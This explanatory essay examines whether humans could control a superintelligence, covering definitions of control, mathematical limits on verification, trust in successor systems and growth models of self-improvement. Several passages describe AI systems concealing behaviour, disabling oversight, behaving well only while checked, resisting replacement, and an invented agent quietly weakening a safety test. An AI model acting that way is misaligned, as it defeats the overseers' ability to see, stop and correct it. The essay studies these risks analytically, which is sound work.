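# Can humans control the emergence of an artificial superintelligence built by companies and governments?

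## What controlling a superintelligence would mean

An artificial superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in almost every cognitive field, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and the design of AI systems. Nobody has publicly shown one. Control is a pressing question because companies already use AI systems in research to develop the next ones, and this could in principle carry AI far past human ability faster than people can react. Controlling a superintelligence would mean keeping its behaviour within limits that people have set. A control method is any rule, program or procedure meant to do that.

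### Good's argument

The worry is decades old. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made a more specific argument. Muehlhauser dates its first version to 1959, but later writers mostly cite the one Good published in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

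I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still, until human intelligence was far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

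Good's argument involves both recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, but the first can happen without the second. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. Suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. However many rounds there are, they take no more than twenty-four months in total. If each round instead takes twice as long as the last because the easy gains have already been made, AI systems still improve themselves, but there is no intelligence explosion. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his three steps establish only that better machines could be built, not how quickly.

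Good was also wrong about dates. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed 1978. That error counts more against his timing than against the mechanism, which does not depend on a date. In the 1965 paper, he wrote that later machines would all be made by ultraintelligent machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His question still matters because anyone who designs a control method for one system and hopes to use it on the next has to guess what those principles will be.

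### A loop with many parts

Good's argument does not require one program to rewrite its own code, although the phrase "self-improvement" suggests this. In the 1962 essay, Good himself imagined machines in such close communication that whether they were one machine or several would be "a matter of definition".

In today's laboratories, the loop can involve people and data centres as well as software. Software agents, which are AI programs that use tools such as code editors to carry out multi-step tasks, write training code and run experiments. Researchers decide which ideas get computing time, and automated tests score the results. Data centres train the next model, which then powers the next set of agents. The slowest part limits the speed of the whole loop, so a laboratory gains little from agents that write code ten times faster if every training run still fills the data centre for three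 months.

This arrangement has an advantage for control, because people can intervene wherever the loop passes through a human decision or a physical machine. But inspecting any one program will not reveal what the whole loop is doing, and the checking can itself become part of the loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research needs, notes that the use of AI in AI research, including safety oversight, is growing rapidly. It raises the concern that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing systems, meaning how fully they pursue what their developers or users intend.

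AI systems might themselves slow the emergence of a superintelligence. Good saw that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes the economist Joshua Gans's more general argument that if people face a control problem when they switch on a powerful AI, then an AI faces one when it switches on a more powerful AI. This would slow development only if a system has goals of its own to protect and can tell that its successor would threaten them. It would not protect people if the system solved its control problem and built a successor that served the system's goals.

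Good also wanted a single machine under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Instead, a small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. Companies lead because training takes costly data centres and scarce engineers, and because they can sell the result. Governments buy these systems, including for defence and intelligence, try to keep other states from getting ahead, and regulate developers. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI require developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their systems. The same mixture of motives lies behind the Super Intelligence Force, a US federal task force announced in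 October 2026, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. Whether humans can control a superintelligence therefore depends partly on which humans are meant, because the engineers who can read a system's logs, the executives who can halt a project and the officials who can compel them are different people.

### See, predict, stop, correct

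Official definitions of control overlap but differ. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, describes control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. The European code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the engineering sense of managing a system towards a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through a feedback loop of monitoring and intervention. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of losing control of AI, so it used the general sense of the word, in which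 controlling something requires assessing it accurately and correcting its course.

To control a superintelligence, people would need four abilities. They would need to monitor what the system can do and is doing, predict what it will do in new situations, stop it, and correct it so that the fault does not return after a restart. Stopping and correcting are both forms of constraint.

Prediction is the only requirement for control that the definitions leave unstated. If a system were slow, people would hardly need to predict what it would do, because they could watch it, notice a problem and step in. The oversight delay is the time between a change in an AI system and an effective human response. People have to foresee any irreversible harm the system can do within that delay, because they can't respond in time to stop it.

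People may be able to stop an AI without being able to check all its work. In an invented case, a company lets an agent edit the code that trains its next model. The agent makes 400 edits a night, and the engineers can read 40 a day. They also have a switch that always halts the agent within a second. After ten days, 3,600 edits are unread, including one from the second night that weakened a safety test.

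The company can always stop the agent, but this doesn't help because nobody knows of a reason to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that control takes information and time as well as a means of stopping, and that an organisation can have the authority to shut a system down without any workable way to use it. Even if the engineers find the bad edit in the third week, halting the agent leaves the new model trained on the altered code. To correct the model, they need a clean earlier copy and a management willing to throw away the training run.

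The company has arguably lost control under the European wording, since it can no longer reliably direct the work. The Safety Report uses a stricter definition, which covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and this company still has a path. Two officials using different definitions could therefore read the same logs and disagree about whether to raise the alarm.

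The agent in this case does not resist human control. The *International AI Safety Report* describes such situations as "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop checking because they trust the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where a system undermines control, for instance by concealing its behaviour, disabling the oversight mechanism or evading attempts to regain control. More reviewers or fewer edits would fix the backlog, but adding reviewers would not catch a system that hides its edits if they all looked in the wrong place. A superintelligence could present both problems at once, since it would work faster than its overseers and, if its goals diverged from theirs, would also be better at concealment.

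All four abilities are possible at once with a simple enough program. Yampolskiy's example is a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which a developer can verify line by line. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 19,683 positions, and a person could check the program's reply to every one. There is no comparable list of every situation that a system that writes software or talks to strangers could face.

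### Who decides what an order means

Even if a system never disobeyed, it would still be unclear what counts as obedience. Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it uses a model of its passenger to infer that he probably wants a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it acts without an order, stopping at a gym because it judges that a workout would do the passenger good.

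The car becomes more useful over the first three types of control, but the passenger's ability to check it weakens with each type. Anyone can tell whether a car has stopped. To judge whether it was right to drive on to the rest stop, an observer has to know what the passenger had in mind. When the car goes to the gym, there is no instruction to compare its behaviour with, and Yampolskiy says plainly that the AI is in control.

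Yampolskiy concludes that neither end of the scale provides both control and safety. Literal obedience is dangerous because people give mistaken and malicious orders, and delegation removes people from charge. He also offers other arguments, including impossibility proofs, that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He chooses the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively, and holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. Someone who accepts his car example can still reject this all-or-nothing standard. The four abilities come in degrees, and a developer who can reliably stop a system at an early stage is better placed than one who cannot, even if neither has a guarantee.

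### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided control methods into capability control, which restricts what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The EA Forum's entry on capability control lists four kinds. Boxing confines the system to an isolated environment. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. Stunting limits its abilities, for example by withholding information or computing power. Tripwires are tests that shut it down when they detect signs of danger. For motivation selection, developers might write the goals down directly, limit their scope, specify a procedure by which the system works out what people would endorse, or start from a system whose goals are already acceptable and make it more capable.

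Bostrom held that either kind of method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent. John Danaher, explaining Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says this is because the system could afterwards have a decisive strategic advantage over people, who might then be unable to constrain it at all. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. The fact that a box holds a system today is little evidence that it would hold one that is better than its builders at finding flaws in boxes.

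That seems to favour motivation selection, and there is a good argument for it. The researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, point out that people have one key advantage over a more intelligent machine because they design it and so get to choose its goals. But it is difficult to confirm that the machine has adopted those goals. A system that behaves well only while someone is checking can pass the same tests as one with the intended goals. Motivation selection therefore depends on people's ability to see what the system is doing, which a wide gap in intelligence weakens.

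Temporary limits may still be very useful if they give people time for that checking, and developers can combine several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research that combines control strategies and tries to estimate how likely they are to succeed together. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent. But if all three miss the same actions, the combination would still miss one in ten, and a capable adversary would look for those actions.

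### Evidence about a system that does not exist

Nobody can test a control method on a superintelligence, so every claim about controlling one has to be inferred from something else. Sienicki and Sienicki separate evidence from existing systems from extrapolation to future ones, and warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the whole pathway. Failures tend to carry over to stronger systems better than successes do, since a method may work on a weak agent only because the agent is weak. If engineers cannot contain a weak agent, they have little reason to be confident that they can contain a strong one, though some failures come from the clumsiness of present systems and may disappear as systems improve.

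| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | What no method can do for every possible program | Whether the systems people actually build are among the hard cases |
| Growth models | How fast self-improvement would run under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold beyond the data behind them |
| Control theory | When feedback comes too late or rests on a wrong model of the system | Exact limits for an AI system whose behaviour nobody can yet write as equations |
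| Experiments | How often weaker overseers catch the faults of stronger systems today | Whether the results survive a much wider gap in ability |
| Measurements inside laboratories | How much AI research AI systems now carry out | How much faster progress becomes as that share rises |
| Incidents | How long people took to notice and stop real agents | How common the failures are that nobody noticed |
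| Game theory | How rivalry can reward haste even among developers who would all prefer caution | Which game the companies and governments are really playing |
| The institutional record | What powers public and company bodies hold, and how they have used them | How those bodies would act in an emergency without precedent |
| Expert judgement | What informed people expect, and where they part ways | Whether they are right about an event that has never happened |

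## Mathematical limits on predicting what a program will do

A person can check a tic-tac-toe program by going through every position on the board. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such check works for programs in general. The best-known case is the halting problem, the question of whether a program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever.

It is easy to tell that a program that counts down from ten will stop and that one that prints the same word in an endless loop will not. But whether a program will stop can be hard to tell even for a short program. A few lines of code can search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. Nobody knows whether that program ever stops, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, dating from 1742, that no such number exists.

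Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

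### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to the control of AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their article in 2021. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm detector, which takes a program and its input and always returns the right answer in a finite time. They assume the best case, in which people have already written down exactly what counts as harm. Even so, the detector is impossible:

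1. Take any program T and any input I, and suppose someone wants to know whether T stops on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run finishes, carries out a harmful action.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if T stops and does none if T runs forever.
4. Run the harm detector on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
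5. The detector has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result, and so there is no perfect harm detector.

The proof does not depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is two instructions long, and the result applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and his co-authors accept this, noting that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch, yet people use their phones every day and are right to feel safe. They doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, because a system that keeps learning is harder to anticipate. That may well be true, but this judgement does not follow from the theorem.

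To get from programs in general to a superintelligence, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine (the idealised computer of Turing's proof) and that its programming language must include at least one operation that harms humans. The paper concludes that no program can compute how to contain it. This argument skips a step, because being able to run any computation is different from acting on the result. An engineer could connect a universal computer to a single green light, and it could only switch the light on or off, whatever it computed. The hard cases are machines that would carry out an instruction such as "run this, then do harm". A superintelligence might be such a machine, but its computing power alone does not make it one.

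### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to other properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. For any such property that some programs have and others lack, no program can determine in every case whether a given program has it.

Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a password checker. A buyer would want to know that the program accepts exactly one password, since a second would be a back door. No general method can determine this for every program. However, Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text or running time. Anyone can count the lines of code, or find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

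Alfonseca and his co-authors state Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and give "harm humans" as an example. This is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs, and harm also depends on timing and the surrounding world. For example, two programs could send a car's brakes the same commands, but only the one that sends them a second later would cause a crash. The paper's main proof does not use Rice's theorem, so this error does not affect it.

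Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem more cleanly in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume there is a "judge", a program that takes an AI model's input and output and returns either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They then show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs would pass the judge on every input. They think a provably aligned AI is still possible, because the difficulty comes from having to handle arbitrary models. In their view, developers should build models whose alignment they can prove from the start.

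### Ways round the result, and what they cost

Engineers usually need to check one particular program or a limited class of programs, rather than an arbitrary one, and the theorem does not settle whether they can.

The "busy beaver" problem shows that a question no program can answer for all machines can be answerable for machines of a given size, though the answer may take a lot of work. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No program can decide, for every machine, whether it will write more than a given number of symbols. When "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" appeared in 2016, nobody knew the busy beaver even for five states. The record holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver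 Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. This took decades, even though each five-state machine can be written on one line.

**Checking a particular network.** Many neural networks are decidable in principle. A feed-forward network passes signals through a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues note that someone could run the judge on each. But a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, has 2^8000 possible values, a number more than 2,400 digits long. A better method divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves as a simple linear function, and checks the regions instead. This takes much less work, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

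In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later tools handle larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to an image can alter the label a network gives it. Frontier language models have at least billions of parameters, and nobody has written a formal statement of good behaviour to check them against.

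Every real computer has a finite memory, so undecidability does not strictly apply to any machine that people could build. This doesn't help much, because even a computer with one megabit of memory, which is tiny, has about 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and his co-authors add that people would need a much bigger computer to check the first one, and an even bigger one to check the second.

**Accepting only checkable programs.** Developers could start with a small set of components they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They could build an unlimited number of safe systems from these components. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, already works this way for restricted programs such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and his co-authors think it could not help with a superintelligence, because people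 would want one for problems like epidemics and climate change, where the input is the state of the world. Their argument is that a restricted superintelligence would not be useful, which does not show that one is impossible.

A laboratory that accepted only components with provable properties would have to give up its most capable systems. These are large neural networks, which developers train instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and a trained network has no list of parts with known meanings.

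Melo and his co-authors also want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt, and suggest that its alignment would then be decidable. That is true only if the inputs also have a maximum length. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and give an unacceptable output exactly when T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it gives an unacceptable output for some n exactly when T eventually stops, so checking it for all n means solving the halting problem again. Large language models do have a maximum input length, so their alignment is decidable, but they are far too large to check exhaustively.

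A gatekeeper could approve only programs that have been proven safe. If the proofs were sound and the definition of harm was right, it would never approve a harmful program. But it would have to refuse some harmless ones, because no detector can perfectly separate harmless programs from harmful ones. With a good enough method of finding proofs, it might refuse few harmless programs. Today, however, it would refuse practically all large networks, and a company that wanted to sell its model would be tempted to relax the rule.

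Developers can also apply the gate to each output instead of to the whole program. Melo and his co-authors describe a scheme in which the judge checks each output before release and replaces it with a harmless dummy answer if it fails. This works for any model that halts, even if no one understands its inner workings, and it is practical for large networks because the judge only has to check the outputs that actually occur. The checks take extra computing time and block some useful answers. Writing the judge is the difficult part, and developers often use another neural network, whose behavior is also unproven.

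Correctly judging each output may not be enough to make an agent safe, because an agent acts in a loop and feeds the results of one step into the next. For example, it could write a file on Monday and a script on Tuesday that are each harmless alone but together delete a company's backups. Melo et al. make the general point that a guarantee for one output does not extend to the whole loop.

**Cutting off a computation.** A fixed time limit is the easiest of these measures to apply, and developers already stop a language model after a set number of steps, even if it has not produced the marker that ends its answer. For an agent, they can also limit the total number of steps across the whole loop. The argument based on HaltHarm no longer works under such a limit, because anyone can find out whether T stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

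But an agent limited to an hour of running time can still do damage in the first minute, or start a copy of itself on a computer where the limit does not apply. To know in advance what it would do in that hour, people would have to simulate both the agent and the part of the world it acts on, and the simulation may run slower than the agent. Short limits reduce this problem, but they also rule out the long projects that make agents valuable.

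### Trusting a successor

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would have to evaluate other AI systems. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that this is safe. It cannot check every choice the successor will make, because a successor worth building will find plans that the agent could not. It therefore has to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

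A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Take any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and any statement P. Löb showed that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. In outline:

1. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard technique for making sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
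2. If L is provable, then P is provable as well, because the system can combine L with the fact that L is provable. The system can prove this step.
3. By assumption, the system can also prove that P is true if P is provable. Putting the two together, it proves that if L is provable, P is true.
4. But that is L itself, so the system has proved L.
5. The system can confirm that L is provable, and P follows.

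A system that could prove that all its own proofs are correct would prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove the false statement 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are correct, and an agent that relies on such a system cannot prove this about a successor that relies on the same one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew this consequence in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. An agent can vouch for a successor only if the successor uses a weaker logical system, so each agent in a sequence must use a weaker one than the agent before it, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes. The agents would become less able to check their successors as those successors became harder to check.

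There are ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers using the second agent only to help prove theorems, without letting it act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. It also reports two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next without the agents' deductive power falling below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposed two that avoid the problem. The obstacle is therefore serious for the most straightforward design, but it doesn't prove that an agent can never have good reason to trust a successor.

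Löb's theorem also has little direct bearing on how companies build AI today. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* already noted in 2014 that the field's recent success had come from statistical learning, after a shift away from logic. A laboratory that trains a new model runs tests and makes a decision without waiting for a proof that the model is safe. The theorem will not slow that process, and it doesn't show that the next model will be dangerous.

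If proofs are too strict a standard, agents might use probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and to improve those probabilities over time. A system that does this, called a logical inductor, can have a form of confidence in its own later judgement. Even if it currently gives a statement a low probability, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 95 percent or more on the condition that it will later put it above 95 percent.

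A logical inductor can also handle sentences that would cause problems for a system based on proof, such as one that amounts to "the later system will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". Either confident answer would be wrong, because a confident yes would make the sentence false and a confident no would make it true. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such sentences converge on the threshold, here 0.5, so they never settle on either answer.

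This solves part of the problem, because a system can rely on its own future beliefs without contradiction. But the results describe long-run behavior and give no date by which the probabilities will be good enough to act on. They apply to later stages of one reasoning process, whereas a real successor might have a different design. They also concern only the accuracy of beliefs, and a successor could use accurate beliefs about the world to pursue goals that nobody intended.

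In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an earlier agent as trusting a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. They sketch proofs that agents which choose actions by expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by probability, can trust their later selves. One proof assumes that the world rewards an agent only for how it behaves, not for how it reasons. Another also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They say such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. Stability is also not enough, because an agent that started with a harmful goal could keep it just as reliably.

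### Can a system certify itself?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (January 2026) raises a broader objection to self-improving systems that check themselves. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a set of abilities, such as adapting to new tasks and transferring skills between them, measured over a stated range of tasks and within a stated budget of computing power, memory and time. Majumdar's theorem is that no program, including one an agent runs on itself, can decide for every agent whether that agent meets the definition. Majumdar concludes that schemes for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they depend on an agent certifying its own generality or its successor's.

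The theorem assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions and that a program can simulate how they interact. It also assumes that some agents meet the definition and others don't, and that the certifier always gives a correct answer. Majumdar then applies Rice's theorem.

That last step seems to have a gap. Rice's theorem covers all computable functions, including those of programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. If an agent can also receive or send only finitely many signals at each step, it can behave in only finitely many ways. A certifier could run the agent on every sequence of signals that the budget allows and look up the resulting behaviour in a table. The table would be enormous, and nobody might know how to fill it in, but a question is undecidable only if no program exists that answers it. The theorem could still hold if the budget grew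 without limit as the tasks got longer.

Even a repaired version of the argument would apply to perfect certificates of general ability, not directly to safety. It also would not rule out self-improvement, since Majumdar accepts that an agent can get better at the tasks it is tested on. A more useful part of the argument does not depend on undecidability. Suppose a standard requires success on 99 percent of tasks, and an agent succeeds on every task in the test set. If two percent of the tasks it meets after release are of a kind it always fails, its success rate is at most 98 percent, below the standard. A guarantee therefore has to state the conditions it covers, which is difficult when a new system is meant to do things nobody has tried before.

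### Guaranteed safety instead of perfect control

Yampolskiy's claim that people cannot fully control an advanced AI goes further than any of these theorems. One of his proofs concerns explicit control, in which the machine takes orders literally. A person gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has followed the order. He argues that the person is not in control in either case.

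This point about language is sound, but it matters little in practice. No human employee could carry out that order either, and one impossible order doesn't prevent a machine from carrying out "stop". Yampolskiy also uses limits like those above to argue that people could not fully predict or verify a system more intelligent than themselves. Under his all-or-nothing standard, a single uncheckable case is enough to establish his conclusion.

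*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for particular AI systems, which is a more modest goal than a proof that covers all programs. It accepts that testing alone is not enough, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users still got past its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers learned to calculate what a particular bridge could carry, without having to prove that bridges in general are safe.

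The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not. The verifier does not have to handle every program, so the proposal does not conflict with the halting problem. In principle, nobody has to understand the neural network either, because the verifier can check a proposed action instead of the system that proposed it.

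Such a guarantee would be only as good as the weakest of its three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to 10, with a proof short enough for people to read, and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. They concede that such guarantees take a great deal of work even for simple properties of ordinary software, and hope that AI systems will do much of it. This could be safe because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even one that took great ingenuity to find, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. A small checker that never changes could also examine the work of each new system, which would partly avoid the problem of trusting a successor.

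Automated proof-finding has improved a lot since then. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced machine-checked solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems have performed much better. Better provers help less with the other two parts, the specification and the world model, because a proof cannot show that people wrote down the right specification or that the model matches the world.

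The specification is easiest to write when the task is narrow. For a program that translates code from one language to another, it can require that both versions give the same results. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the specification would have to define harm, and whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it. A rough substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, might work well until a capable system started looking for harmful actions that the list allowed.

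World models are even harder to build when they must include people. Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a form of general AI, and that people might not be able to read it. They suggest allowing for a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This is sensible, but the wider the range, the fewer useful actions will be provably safe.

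They also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will in fact be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps, 37 percent after 1,000, and almost zero after 10,000. The true probability of safety could be much higher, since many errors would be harmless, but the proof would not establish that.

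They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a strong reply. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people couldn't read or check.

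For now, the approach looks most practical for the equipment around an AI system. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. Such limits would not require predicting what the AI will do next, so they might remain effective for several generations of AI systems, but they would still depend on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

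## Models of how fast self-improvement could run

How well people can check AI systems also depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones. Economists model that speed with equations they first developed to explain how research drives economic growth.

### The growth model

The model tracks software efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to build an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. Efficiency A grows with cumulative research effort E, all the research done so far, as A = E^r. The exponent r measures research returns, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The pace of research is proportional to A, because the same chips can do twice as much research when the software is twice as efficient.

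The time each doubling takes follows from these assumptions:

1. For efficiency to double, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, AI systems do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

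Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and a laboratory needs 3 months for a full safety check. The table shows how many months each doubling would take.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 39.4 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 12 | 53 |
| All six | 36 | 72 | 172 |

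At r = 2, the fifth doubling takes exactly as long as the check. The sixth starts after about 34 months and takes less time than the check, so from then on the software's efficiency more than doubles before the laboratory finishes checking it. At r = 1, the laboratory always finishes the check nine months before the next doubling is complete.

If r = 2 and nothing else changed, the model would fit an infinite number of doublings into 41 months. No real software could improve that much, so progress would speed up only until it reached a limit the model leaves out.

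People would have much more time if r were only slightly above 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take about 11 percent less time than the one before, and about seven years would pass before a doubling took less time than the check.

But the starting speed also matters. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month instead of twelve. Each of the first four doublings then takes less than three months, and efficiency rises sixteenfold in under seven months. The laboratory still falls behind, even though progress is slowing throughout. People therefore need to know whether progress is accelerating and how long the next doubling will take compared with their oversight delay.

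### Estimates of research returns

Nobody has yet observed a laboratory where AI systems do all the research, so researchers estimate r from years when people did most of it. When progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of 1.

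The growth rates of efficiency and research effort are both uncertain. Cunningham et al. list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on model size and on whether they cover all of training or only its first stage. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1. Research effort is hard to measure. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, but the laboratories do not publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

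Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published two well-known analyses in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed past efficiency gains in software and concluded that r could well be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how far and how fast such an explosion would go, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*

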